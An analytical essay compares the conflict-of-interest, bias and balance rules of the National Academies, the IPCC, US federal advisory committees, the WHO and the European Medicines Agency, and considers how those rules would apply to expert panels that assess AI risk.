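# Conflict-of-interest and balance rules of scientific advisory bodies, and what they offer panels on AI risk

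## Why advisory bodies have rules on who may sit

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts who answer questions for a government, regulator or other decision-maker. These are usually questions that the decision-maker must act on but lacks the knowledge to settle, such as whether a vaccine is safe or which of two proposed telescopes deserves public money. The members read the research, hear evidence, argue among themselves and write down their judgment, but they do not make the decision. Under the U.S. Code's chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the function of such a committee is "advisory only", and the official or agency concerned decides.

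A panel without power depends on its credibility, and readers have little besides the membership to judge it by. *Our Study Process* describes how this arises at the National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government. The Academies first agree with the sponsor on a statement of task, which fixes the questions. The committee then collects evidence in mostly public meetings, but it deliberates in private and keeps its drafts confidential. Outside experts comment anonymously on the draft. A member who disagrees may publish a dissent; otherwise the report stands as the work of the whole committee. Readers can therefore look up who served on the committee, but not who argued for a particular sentence.

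That makes the membership an obvious target. In their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the Academies warned that allegations of conflict or imbalance can undermine the conclusions of a fully competent committee. A task group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared the policies of several scientific bodies for an IPCC (2011) background paper and found that they typically aim to protect the integrity of the results and improve public confidence in them. A report can achieve one of these aims without the other. If a member owns shares in an affected company but weighs the evidence fairly, the report may be sound but easy to dismiss. People may also trust a report that was distorted by a member's undeclared tie.

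Nobody can observe a member's motives, so the rules address circumstances rather than character. In 2003 the Academies described their conflict rules as "objective and prophylactic", meaning that they remove a compromising situation before it can do harm and imply no judgment about how the person would have behaved. An institution can therefore turn away an eminent scientist without accusing her of anything, but the rules will sometimes exclude a person who would have been impartial.

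### Four concepts and their remedies

A conflict of interest is a current interest, usually financial, that could impair a member's objectivity or that the panel's findings could directly benefit or harm. The National Academies give the example of a study of how the government should regulate an application of biotechnology. A member with a large shareholding in a biotechnology company that the regulation would affect has a conflict, because the advice could change the shares' value. The usual remedy is to keep that person off the panel. The Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) allows an exception only for a conflict that the Academies judge unavoidable and make public. Under the IPCC's policy (2024), people can resolve a conflict and stay, for example by selling the interest or by withdrawing from related discussions and decisions.

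These policies use "bias" to mean a strongly held view from which the holder does not stand to gain personally. For example, an economist who has argued in print for ten years that a carbon tax is the best climate policy earns nothing if a panel she joins on that subject agrees with her. The Academies may appoint her if she remains open to evidence that could change her mind, though they may then need to add members with contrasting views. They bar someone for bias only if that person is closed to any new learning or discussion on the issue.

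Advisory bodies have reason to treat firm opinions differently from financial stakes. Excluding everyone with a firm opinion would deprive a panel of many of the people who have studied the question longest. Including opposing views can also offset the effect of a member's opinion, because colleagues can ask for the evidence behind it and the member can revise it. Balance does much less to offset a financial stake. If a panel seats a shareholder of one company beside a shareholder of its rival, two members have a financial interest in the outcome, and a sceptical reader has more reason to doubt the panel than if it had seated only one.

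Whether a tie counts as a bias or a conflict of interest depends on the study's question as well as the person. The Academies' 2003 policy gave the example of a consultant to an aerospace company who joins a broad study of future space missions. The Academies classed that tie as a possible bias because the company had only a general business interest in the subject. For a study with narrower financial consequences, such as an evaluation of one proprietary technology, they called for a careful look at conflicts.

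A panel is balanced when its members' combined expertise and perspectives suit the task. A public health study, for example, may need microbiologists, epidemiologists and statisticians. If the committee has ten distinguished microbiologists and no statistician, the analysis may fail even if no member has a conflict of interest, and the remedy is to appoint someone with the missing expertise. Balance also involves more than disciplines. The Academies have long held that some studies need an "industrial" or an "environmental" perspective, but they insist that members who bring one serve as individual experts and do not represent an industry or a cause.

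Rules on independence from sponsors separate a panel from whoever pays for it. An agency that pays for a review of its own research programme has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict, but its employees may know the programme better than anyone. The Academies generally keep a sponsor's employees off the committee, with a narrow exception for people who bring unique expertise and have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the matter. Scientists at government laboratories often qualify, while senior officials who make policy do not. Once the parties have settled the task and the budget, the sponsor cannot control the study or suggest changes to the report.

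The separation is never total, because the sponsor helps to frame the question and pays for the work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), as the audit arm of Congress was then called, found in *The National Academy of Sciences and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) that the federal government had supplied about $145 million, or 85 percent, of the Academies' funding in fiscal year 1997. The Academies can refuse such a sponsor a seat and a veto, but they can hardly refuse its money, although they can choose among sponsors. In their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, they now commit to avoiding sponsors whom others may see as advocates for specific policy or social outcomes.

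### The National Academies, the IPCC and federal advisory committees

The National Academies grew out of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863, and now include academies of engineering and medicine. They honour leading scientists with membership, but committees of unpaid experts from inside and outside the Academies do most of their advisory work. About 6,000 people volunteer each year. In figures that the GAO took from a 1998 Academy report, 55 percent of committee members came from academia and 24 percent from industry.

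The National Academy of Sciences' rules on committee membership rest partly on a 1997 law. Early that year, a federal appeals court held that an Academy committee working for the Department of Health and Human Services was a federal advisory committee and so had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. The Academy asked Congress for relief. Its officials feared losing sole authority over appointments, and they argued that open deliberations would inhibit debate and deter recruits. The GAO asked 12 current and former committee members whether they would serve if deliberations were open. Three said probably not, two said they would, and six said it would depend on the topic. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the answers lend some support to the Academy's concern about recruitment.

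Congress exempted the Academy's committees from FACA in December 1997 but attached conditions. The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints or intends to appoint and give the public a reasonable opportunity to comment, before the appointments where practicable. Candidates must tell the Academy about relevant conflicts of interest. The Academy must make its "best efforts" to ensure that the membership is fairly balanced, that the report reflects the Academy's independent judgment, and that no member has a conflict, unless the Academy finds the conflict unavoidable and promptly discloses it. The sanction is indirect, in that a federal agency may not use the advice of a committee that was appointed in breach of these requirements or that an agency actually managed or controlled. The standard is fairly soft because the Academy decides for itself what counts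 as balanced and which conflicts are unavoidable.

Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, which decide the scope of each assessment and accept the finished reports. Scientists write the reports, which assess existing knowledge about climate change and are supposed to stay neutral on policy. For the Seventh Assessment Report, governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chose 664 of them, from 111 countries. According to a British government call for applicants, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), the selection criteria include the range of views, geography, gender and a mixture of newcomers and veterans.

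For its first two decades, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, noted this in its 2010 review, *Climate change assessments*. Critics had questioned the IPCC chair's work advising energy companies and sitting on their boards, and had objected that authors were assessing their own research. The reviewers did not investigate whether the criticism was justified, but they recommended a rigorous policy because a body that issues expert judgments on matters of such public importance has to protect its independence and the public's confidence in it. In November 2011 the IPCC approved a policy that borrowed the Academies' distinction between conflicts and biases.

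US federal advisory committees are much more varied. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because it worried that committees were multiplying without adequate review or accountability. The act covers almost any panel, board or task force that a president or agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, but exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees and those that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting, and most meetings must be open to the public. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee will perform, a requirement whose meaning lawyers have often disputed. The act also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the authority that appoints the members. Safeguards against the appointing authority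 matter because the agency that receives the advice commonly also picks the advisers.

### Three kinds of panel on AI

Panels that judge the risks of artificial intelligence do at least three different jobs, and a conflict can do different damage in each.

Some panels, such as the IPCC, write assessments for governments and the public that survey the published research and state what it supports. A single finding seldom determines whether a company succeeds or fails. An author with a stake is more likely to affect the emphasis, such as which studies a chapter leads with or how much uncertainty the summary conveys. Co-authors and outside reviewers can catch some of this if they know the subject well enough to notice.

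Other panels advise a regulator, which may want to know whether a particular AI model's safeguards are adequate, or how capable a system must be before stricter duties apply to it. The answer can cost or save an identifiable company money. This is the closest equivalent to the biotechnology study and the strongest case for exclusion.

In an expert elicitation, an organiser asks each expert for a probability, such as the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster of a given size by a given year, and often pools the replies. Organisers can use formal or informal methods. The 2010 review of the IPCC cited research in which informal methods, especially those that aim for consensus, often gave extreme outcomes less weight than formal methods did, and so may have understated the uncertainty. This matters for AI risk because the questions are often about extreme outcomes.

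In an expert elicitation, the choice of experts directly affects the pooled estimate. If ten experts reply and the organiser takes the mean, replacing one estimate of 20 percent with one of 1 percent lowers the pooled figure by 1.9 percentage points. The organiser can repeat the calculation without the experts who have industry ties and publish both figures, which a panel writing a consensus text cannot easily do. The recalculated figure is informative only if enough well-informed experts without ties took part.

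A panel on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, may not find enough qualified experts without conflicts of interest. The people who know most about these systems often work for the companies that develop them or receive money from those companies. Researchers elsewhere may hold company grants, do paid consulting, or rely on a developer for computing credits or for access to its models that outsiders do not get. Industry experts have always sat on advisory panels, as the Academies' own figures show, but the ordinary rules are based on the assumption that for most seats somebody equally qualified has no conflict. The Academies make an exception for a conflict they consider unavoidable, but only after failing to find such a person who is also available to serve. On a panel about frontier AI, that search could fail for many seats, and the exception would become a normal way of joining.

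## What counts as a conflict of interest

How often a panel needs such exceptions depends on how broadly its rules define a conflict. The National Academies and the IPCC started from nearly the same definition, which the Academies wrote down in 2003. The Academies have since replaced it with a list of financial circumstances that staff can check against a form, while the IPCC has kept the general definition, which someone has to interpret for each author.

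### The National Academies' financial test

Under the National Academies policy that took effect on September 7, 2021, a candidate has a conflict if she, her spouse, her domestic partner or her dependent child owns a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". She also has a conflict if she currently works for an organisation whose finances the committee could affect in that way, or is tied to it through a business partnership, paid consulting, a directorship or trusteeship, service as its representative or expert witness, or some kinds of research support. An engineer at a carmaker therefore has a conflict in a study of car regulation even if she owns no shares and would earn the same salary whatever the committee concluded.

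An unpaid director or expert witness still has a conflict, while an unpaid scientific adviser only has to declare the tie. Treating directors this way is reasonable because they have a duty to look after the organisation's interests, and an expert witness has at least helped one side in a dispute.

Many cases depend on the phrase "directly and predictably", which the National Academies do not define. Taken literally, it might exclude nobody, because an advisory report changes no one's wealth until an agency acts on it. In their 2003 guidelines for regulatory studies, the Academies avoided this problem by asking which interests would be affected if a regulator based its action or inaction on the report. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which applies to their internal oversight boards, gives an example of a less immediate effect. A board reviews the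 work plan for a study that will evaluate a federal programme, and one board member works for the contractor that runs the programme. Changes to the plan could influence the study's findings, which could affect the contractor's finances. The Academies consider this direct and predictable enough to keep the member out of the review. Evidently, an effect can take several steps and still count if it is foreseeable and reaches an identifiable party.

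In a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) called this test too narrow. It complained that the Academies consider interests that a committee could affect but ignore those that could affect the committee. It wanted them to count any tie that could influence a member or the public's perception of her objectivity. The criticism has some force when a member feels loyal to a company whose finances the report will not affect. But a test based on public perception has no obvious limit, because opponents of a report can make almost any tie look suspicious. Candidates also could not tell in advance whether they would pass.

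### Thresholds and exemptions

The Academies disregard diversified mutual funds and similar investments, as well as any single financial asset worth less than $15,000. The exemption for diversified funds is easy to defend. If a carmaker's shares make up 1 percent of a fund and fall by 10 percent, a member with $200,000 in the fund loses $200.

The $15,000 floor is more arbitrary. According to the IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), the Academies and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not then require people to declare holdings below $10,000, while Britain's Royal Society set its limit at £25,000. As POGO pointed out, the Academies' present floor applies to each asset separately. A member could own $14,999 of shares in each of ten drug companies, almost $150,000 in all, without having a conflict in a study of drug prices. POGO would abolish the floor, but then a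 single inherited share could disqualify someone. A limit on a member's combined holdings in the affected industry would avoid both problems.

Income has no minimum threshold, so a consultant who earns $500 a year from a drug company has a conflict, whereas a shareholder with $14,000 in the same company does not. This makes some sense, because a client can influence a consultant by offering or withholding further work, while a company has no comparable influence over a small shareholder. The treatment of spouses is harder to justify. A candidate has a conflict if her husband owns $20,000 of shares in a carmaker. If he instead earns $200,000 a year working there, she must declare his job, but the Academies do not list it as a conflict, even though the household has far more to lose.

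Research support from an affected company counts as a conflict unless the company awards it on merit and does not restrict how the scientist conducts the research or publishes the results. A funder that cannot suppress an unwelcome finding has less power over the scientist. POGO nevertheless called the exemption a potentially massive loophole, arguing that a doctor who depends on a drug company's money has a conflict whatever the terms. The terms cover only the current grant, and the doctor may hope for another.

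The Academies partly addressed this in 2003 by treating current funding from an affected company as a conflict in a regulatory study if the study's outcome could directly affect the funding, even if the scientist was free to publish. The 2021 wording has no such condition. It also does not specify who must judge the merit, so a company's own selection panel might qualify. The exemption could cover an AI developer's unrestricted grant to a university laboratory, and the same wording removes such a grant from the ordinary list of ties that members must declare.

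Only current ties disqualify a candidate. Someone whose consulting contract ended last month has to declare it but may serve. POGO would disqualify people for relevant ties from the previous ten years, because former clients can become clients again. That rule would apply to a consultant who ends a contract just before her appointment and resumes it afterwards, but also to a professor who left a company's laboratory nine years ago. In a field where many academics once worked in industry, the Academies would have to make exceptions far more often.

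The 2021 test is stricter than its predecessor for consultants and expert witnesses. Under the 2003 guidelines, consulting for a company affected by a regulatory study was a conflict only if the study could directly affect the consulting relationship or if the consulting was directly related to the study's subject. POGO found that a member of an Academies committee on waste from oversized drug vials was also working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour. The committee reported in February 2021. The lawsuit accused Merck of illegally delaying competition and did not concern vials, so it was unclear whether the work was a conflict under the 2003 guidelines, which mentioned testimony on the study's own subject. Under the 2021 test, the answer depends on whether advice about vials could directly and predictably affect Merck, which according to POGO also sells drugs in overly large doses,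 regardless of the lawsuit's subject.

The National Academies' financial test does not appear to have changed since 2021. Their *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised on January 28, 2025, has the same definition, floor and exemptions as the 2021 policy. So does their policy for oversight boards, revised two days later. The Academies had made an earlier change in 2017, after it emerged that some committee members had not disclosed industry relationships. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies would begin printing members' conflicts in their reports.

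### The IPCC's general principle

The IPCC defines a conflict as any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. It deliberately did not try to list every such interest. Its task group reasoned that no list could anticipate every situation, because people's roles range from lead author to chair and the working groups draw on scientific communities with different practices. More ties would count as conflicts for people in senior positions, especially those who represent the IPCC in public.

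If the circumstances could lead a reasonable outsider to question someone's objectivity, the IPCC requires that person to declare a potential conflict. The WHO had a similar standard, the "reasonable person on the street". The IPCC distinguishes a conflict from bias by asking whether the person could secure "a direct and material gain" through the outcome of a report. The interest must also be current. An author's application for a job at an oil company counts, but the possibility that she might apply one day does not.

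These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Someone who chairs an advocacy group without pay meets the general definition, because she has a professional interest that could impair her objectivity, but she may gain nothing material from any report. The IPCC includes membership of advocacy groups' boards among the interests that people may have to declare, but says these ties are not necessarily conflicts. The people who review her form have to decide whether hers is one.

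The tests can also give different results when a person gives up the money but keeps the position. When his work for energy companies drew criticism, IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri replied that he had been cleared of any conflict and had given away everything the companies paid him for his board work (Lincoln Daily News, 2010). Under the Academies' present test, the donation would make no difference, because a director has a conflict with or without pay if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the company. Under the IPCC's test, the donation removes the most obvious material gain, but reviewers would still have to ask whether the companies obtained an unfair advantage.

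### A carmaker's consultant under both tests

Suppose a professor of engineering advises a carmaker for a fee, and an advisory body wants her on a panel to judge proposed limits on car emissions. Staff at the Academies would ask whether the panel's advice could directly and predictably affect the carmaker. It could, because stricter limits would raise the carmaker's costs. They would then check whether her tie is on the list, which includes paid consulting. She therefore has a conflict, however small the fee and whether she advises on engines or seat belts.

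The IPCC does not recommend regulations, but one can apply its test to the same facts. She would have to declare the tie, because it is current and a reasonable person might question the objectivity of someone paid by a company that the limits would affect. Reviewers would then consider what she or the carmaker could gain and how much influence she would have over the text. If she designs engines that the limits would make impossible to sell, they could hardly deny that she has a conflict. If she gives occasional advice on seat belts and would be one of fifteen authors, they could reasonably decide that she has none.

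Changing the professor's tie changes the result:

| Tie | National Academies (2021) | IPCC (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Current paid consulting for the carmaker | Conflict | Must declare; reviewers decide |
| Consulting that ended last year | No conflict, but must declare | Normally outside the policy |
| $12,000 of the carmaker's shares | No conflict | Must declare if significant and relevant; reviewers decide |
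| Unrestricted grant from the carmaker, awarded on merit | No conflict | Must declare if significant and relevant; reviewers decide |
| Unpaid seat on the carmaker's board | Conflict | Must declare if significant and relevant; reviewers decide |
| Ten years of articles in favour of strict limits | Possible bias; must declare articles from the last five years | Bias, which the IPCC manages through balance |

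Under the Academies' list, similar candidates get the same result, and candidates can mostly work out for themselves whether they have a conflict. But some results are odd. A professor whose laboratory depends on a carmaker's unrestricted grant passes, while one who earns $500 for advice on seat belts does not. The IPCC's reviewers can avoid both results, but two groups of reviewers may decide the same case differently, and outsiders cannot easily check their reasoning because the forms are confidential.

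IAP, an international network of science academies, also preferred judgment to fixed rules. It noted that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions that others could easily see as conflicts, and concluded that it could not adopt rigid standards.

### How the definition moved between fields

The IPCC's definition came from outside climate science. According to the IPCC, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, requested a review from the InterAcademy Council in March 2010, and the council delivered it on August 30. The review, *Climate change assessments*, suggested that the IPCC "may want to consider" several features of the US Academies' policy. These included distinguishing conflict from bias, separating current conflicts from potential ones, and taking a broad view of financial interests that included patents, honoraria and research funding. It also suggested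 looking at whether authors would be judging their own work or their employer's, and whether their public statements showed a fixed position. It left the choice to the IPCC and asked it to weigh the credibility of the process against the burden on volunteers.

The IPCC's task group found the rules for salaried international civil servants unsuitable and a possible deterrent to unpaid scientists, so it relied mainly on the policies of bodies that also depend on volunteers. The wording shows that it drew on the Academies' 2003 policy, which had the same example of the job application and the same two-part definition, except that it referred to an unfair *competitive* advantage. The task group decided to cover apparent conflicts as well as real ones, although it had found that the Academies' definition did not explicitly include apparent ones.

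The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on biodiversity, much as the IPCC does for climate change. The secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) drafted a conflict-of-interest policy for IPBES's first plenary session, in January 2013. UNEP's *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* (2012) copies the IPCC's definition almost word for word, with the name of the organisation changed. Where the IPCC suggests that people resolve a conflict by "divesting themselves" of an interest, the draft mistakenly has "diverting themselves".

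The drafters changed the procedures more than the definition. They required declarations from reviewers as well as authors, and proposed a group of three specialists to advise on difficult cases. The declaration form also included a note about a US$10,000 threshold for financial interests. The IPCC has amended its policy three times since 2012 (in 2014, 2016 and 2024), but its current definition still matches the one that the biodiversity drafters copied.

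IPBES could easily borrow the IPCC's definition because jobs, shares and consulting contracts work in much the same way in every field. But the borrowing is poor evidence that the definition works well, because the IPCC had approved its policy only a year before the IPBES draft and the drafters had little experience to go on. Some fields also need rules of their own. The IPCC's task group observed that health and climate change present different types of conflict. It also noted that the WHO required experts to report everything related to the tobacco industry from the previous four years, but let them judge whether most other ties were relevant. A new panel could likewise adopt a general definition and add a stricter rule for the industry that causes most concern in its field.

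### Whether a scientist's convictions can be a conflict

Some specialists in medical guidelines reject the Academies' and the IPCC's distinction between bias and conflict. In *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010), Gordon Guyatt, Elie Akl and colleagues proposed that guideline panels give intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. For example, a cardiologist who ran an important trial of a drug could explain the evidence to the panel but not help decide whether to recommend the drug. The argument is that a panel should care about anything that distorts judgment. A scientist who has spent fifteen years arguing that a drug works could lose much of her reputation if the panel finds that it does not, and that may matter more to her than a consulting fee.

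Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued against this extension in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). Every researcher has convictions, training and a career, so if these can be conflicts, everyone has one, and the term no longer helps an institution decide whom to exclude. Nor can an institution ask a researcher to give up her intellectual history, as it can ask her to sell shares or end a contract. Bero and Grundy also feared that a broad definition would draw attention away from financial ties.

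Guyatt and Akl's side is right that an error does the same damage whatever caused it. Material and intellectual stakes are also harder to separate than the IPCC's wording suggests, because winning a scientific dispute can bring grants and promotions. Bero and Grundy's objection is strongest against a rule that counts any published opinion as a conflict, since every scientist has opinions. It is weaker against a rule that covers only scientists who did the specific work under review, because few of them ran the trial that the panel is judging.

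The National Academies had made a similar distinction in 2003. Members could serve when the literature under review included their own publications, as it commonly does, but they had a conflict if the study's central purpose was to evaluate their own work or their immediate employer's. A scientist with a fixed position on an issue ordinarily had only a bias, but the Academies might find a conflict if she was currently president of a professional society that held the same position, because the office gave her a related interest or duty. In their 2021 policy, the Academies listed only financial conflicts as disqualifying and covered such affiliations under the rules on declaration.

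The IPCC's Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate change, went further in an interim note of October 2010. According to the task group, the note's examples of conflicts included a lead author who sat on the board of an advocacy group, a coordinating lead author who was chief editor of a journal, and a lead author who issued a press release that prejudged the assessment. None of these examples depended on financial gain. The IPCC's later policy is milder. People must declare significant and relevant non-financial interests, and reviewers then decide whether these amount to a conflict.

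A dispute over research on monkeys and other primates shows why the choice matters. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* concerns a provisional Academies committee that was to examine the need for primates in research funded by the National Institutes of Health. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in methods that avoid animals, and two of those three also used animals. Some researchers who use animals could lose grants and facilities if the committee found that science needs fewer primates, so they may have a material interest in the finding as well as an opinion about it.

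Excluding everyone who had worked with animals would still have left a committee with little knowledge of what the experiments require. Bero and Grundy's approach fits this case better, since the Academies could appoint more experts in the alternatives. That would not be enough if the committee were considering whether to close a particular primate centre and the centre's director were a member, because she would be judging her own work whatever views her colleagues held.

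The same distinction applies to AI. A researcher who has published a high estimate of the risk holds a view that a panel can balance with other views. But if the panel must decide whether a safety test she designed is adequate, she has a stake in one answer, even if nobody pays her for the test.

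## What members must declare, and who sees it

An advisory body can apply its definition of a conflict of interest only to ties it knows about, and it learns of most of them from the candidates. A candidate fills in a form, officials or colleagues decide whether anything on it matters, and the body then publishes all, some or none of it. A relevant tie may go unpublished because the candidate leaves it off, the form does not cover it, or the reviewers think it harmless. A reader who discovers the tie later usually cannot tell which of these happened.

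### What the forms cover

The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* consists mainly of yes-or-no questions with space for details. Authors, review editors, elected leaders and their professional staff must declare:

- positions and working relationships with other climate bodies, such as the UN climate convention (UNFCCC)
- pay from any organisation with an interest in the subject of their IPCC work
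- research support from such an organisation, including premises, equipment, assistants and paid travel
- shares and business interests in such a company, except through diversified funds that they do not control
- patents and other intellectual property that the IPCC's work might affect
- expert opinions or testimony that they are giving for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process
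- editorial jobs, government functions and seats on boards or advisory committees that outsiders might see as a conflict
- fees for speaking publicly about the subject, and the name of whoever pays their IPCC travel costs

Members must also declare anything else that others might think affects their objectivity, attach a CV and report later changes. The question about research support covers equipment and facilities, so an AI panel that copied it would also learn about any free computing time members received from a developer.

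The IPCC also asks whether the work could *adversely* affect people close to the member, such as siblings or colleagues. This wording is oddly narrow, because a member whose brother's company stood to gain could truthfully answer no. The guidance printed with the form is broader, covering any interest of close associates that might sway the member.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) covers a longer period. It requires members to disclose several kinds of tie that do not disqualify them, including relationships from the previous five years with organisations whose finances the study could affect. These include former jobs, consulting contracts, directorships and unpaid advice, as well as the relationships of a spouse, partner or dependent child. The Academies publish this information when they form the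 committee and again in its report.

Members must also disclose ties from the same period to organisations that have taken a public position on an issue central to the study. The Academies give the example of a member of a study on federal investment in forecasting who sat on the board of a non-profit that had taken a position on increasing funding for weather satellites. Members must also disclose their own publications and public statements in which they take a position on such an issue. The Academies can require them to disclose anything else that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's work. For example, readers should know if a member of a study on fuel efficiency has an adult daughter who is vice president for engineering at a carmaker.

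Readers can use this information to check a panel's balance as well as its members' financial interests. They might notice, for example, that five members have argued for a subsidy and none against it. The main weakness is that it can be unclear what counts as taking a position. An economist who calls for a carbon tax in a newspaper has clearly taken one, but an economist who publishes only estimates of the tax's benefits may decide that she has not.

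### Three degrees of openness

The IPCC keeps nearly all declarations confidential. The WHO and the National Academies publish selected information from theirs. The European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, puts every expert's declaration online.

| Body | Past ties covered | What the public sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | None | Conflicts that the IPCC tolerates, with its reasons | All other declarations |
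| WHO | Four years | Summaries of significant interests | Exact sums, and interests that staff consider minor |
| National Academies | Five years | Conflicts, other relevant ties, publications | The forms themselves, and unrestricted grants awarded on merit |
| European Medicines Agency | Three years for jobs, consulting and clinical trials | Every declaration, with a CV | Ties that the form does not cover |

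At the IPCC, the elected leaders of each working group assess the authors' forms. A conflict-of-interest committee assesses the leaders' forms and takes difficult cases. This committee consists of the IPCC's most senior elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations. The leaders have to step aside when their own cases come up. The secretariat keeps the records for five years after the assessment cycle and then destroys them.

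Confidentiality keeps members' finances private and may make their declarations more candid. A scientist might tell a few colleagues about a pending job application that she would never put online. But once the secretariat destroys the records, not even the IPCC can check whether the committee judged a case well.

At the WHO, staff compare each form with the expert's CV and search the internet for anything missing. They also publish candidates' names and short biographies at least two weeks before the first meeting, so that outsiders can report undeclared interests. If staff let someone with a significant interest take part, fully or partly, they must disclose the interest to the other participants and in the report. The chair reads out a summary at the start of the meeting.

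These summaries leave out much detail. The WHO describes any shareholding above $5,000 as "significant", so a reader cannot distinguish $6,000 from $600,000, although staff must always mention a controlling interest. It is also unclear how binding the duty to publish is. Under its manual (WHO 2017), the organisation may publish an expert's interests if the Director-General thinks this is best for the WHO, and only after consulting the expert.

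The European Medicines Agency leaves its staff much less discretion over publication. It posts each declaration with the expert's CV and an automatic label of direct interests, indirect interests or none. Minutes of its scientific committees record any restrictions on a member's role. A journalist can therefore see ties that the agency considered harmless and question that judgment. A former colleague or a rival company may also notice that a contract is missing. The agency runs its own checks before and after experts take part, and has a "breach of trust" procedure for those who file incomplete or incorrect declarations.

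This openness reduces the privacy of experts and their relatives. Experts must declare the direct interests of spouses, children and parents, so a mother's job at a drug company can become public even though she never agreed to advise anyone. The labels are also crude, since "direct interests" covers both a small shareholding and a career in the industry. The agency's categories of interest do not include published opinions, so the register is less useful than the Academies' lists for judging balance. Filling a register also takes effort. When the database was new, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that it contained about 5,000 names but had no declaration for nearly half of them. The agency barred those experts from its work until they signed one.

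### Full compliance and thin forms at the IPCC

A body can collect a form from every member and still learn little from them. The IPCC (2016) reviewed the first years of its conflict-of-interest committee, which began work in March 2012. By that June, every elected leader had submitted a form, and the committee recorded 100 percent compliance again in 2013 and 2014. In March 2013 it examined all 45 forms and found no conflicts.

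Several committee members were uneasy from the start because the forms contained so little. Before the leadership elections of October 2015, many nominees answered only "No" to all three questions on the form. The chair wrote to national contacts asking for fuller answers, and two months later the secretariat wrote to the nominees directly. The committee eventually had 87 forms for the election, plus some for candidates nominated at the meeting. When a form gave too little detail, the committee checked the answers against the candidate's CV. It again found no conflicts, but it told the governments that the process should not work this way.

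Much of the problem was the wording. On the old form, people had to say whether they had any significant and relevant activities "that might be considered conflicts of interest". This meant deciding for themselves what counted as a conflict, which was the committee's job. A scientist who consulted for an energy company but thought the work harmless could honestly answer no, and the committee would not learn about the company. On the present form, members report facts, such as who pays them, and the reviewers judge whether there is a conflict.

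The results have not changed much. For 2025, the IPCC (2026) reported that its committee had reviewed 46 leaders' forms, found all of them in order and identified no conflict. The working groups' annual reports listed none either. Perhaps governments no longer nominate people with serious conflicts, nominees resolve them beforehand, or the committee is lenient. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart because they cannot see the forms, and a compliance rate based on how many people replied does not show whether their replies were complete.

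The early reviews did reveal one kind of tie, as some IPCC leaders also represented their governments in UN climate negotiations, where delegates draw on the IPCC's findings. The committee decided that a co-chair in this role had no conflict, but advised her not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC. It also had the secretariat seat the leaders away from their national delegations when governments approved reports. So the declarations had some effect even though the official count of conflicts stayed at zero.

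### Undisclosed ties at the National Academies

In May 2016, a National Academies committee of 20 members published a report on genetically engineered crops. The report largely cleared the crops of causing environmental or safety problems, and stated that the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) checked the claim about conflicts against public records. Krimsky was a professor at Tufts University, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that opposes such crops.

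They searched patent records, CVs, news articles, databases of industry collaborations and the funding statements in scientific papers. They counted a conflict if, from 2012 to 2016, a member had a relevant patent or patent application, or was linked to a company with a stake in the crops through shares, an advisory post, research funding, a job or consulting work. Unlike the Academies, they set no minimum value for shares and included some ties that had already ended.

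Six of the 20 members had at least one such conflict. Five had received research funding from companies, and five had patents. All of these financial interests favoured the crops. Krimsky and Schwab also reported that these six members provided all the committee's expertise in several key subjects, including plant breeding and weed science.

The looser criteria do not explain most of the result. Five of the six had a patent or company funding while they served on the committee, so they apparently met the Academies' own requirement that an interest be current. There is weaker evidence of how much the ties were worth. Every patent owner the study names is a university or research foundation, and Krimsky and Schwab did not establish what the inventors earned. But the study may have missed other conflicts, because Krimsky and Schwab could not see members' investments or most of their grants.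 Two of the six had also consulted extensively for biotechnology companies, but Krimsky and Schwab left this out because they could not date the work.

The National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with the Academies' policy and that it was "unfair and disingenuous" to judge the committee by outsiders' criteria. They added that the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications, heard evidence at three public meetings and 15 webinars, and posted the funding sources of hundreds of the works it cited. This is relevant to the quality of the report but does not answer the point about the five members with current ties.

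Both sides could still be right, because the members may have declared everything and staff may have concluded that the ties were not close enough to the study to be conflicts. Only the forms could settle this, and the Academies keep them confidential. Omissions by members are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because outsiders had sent the Academies a letter documenting the patents and research funding of two of the six. The Academies did not publish that letter or other comments on the committee's composition.

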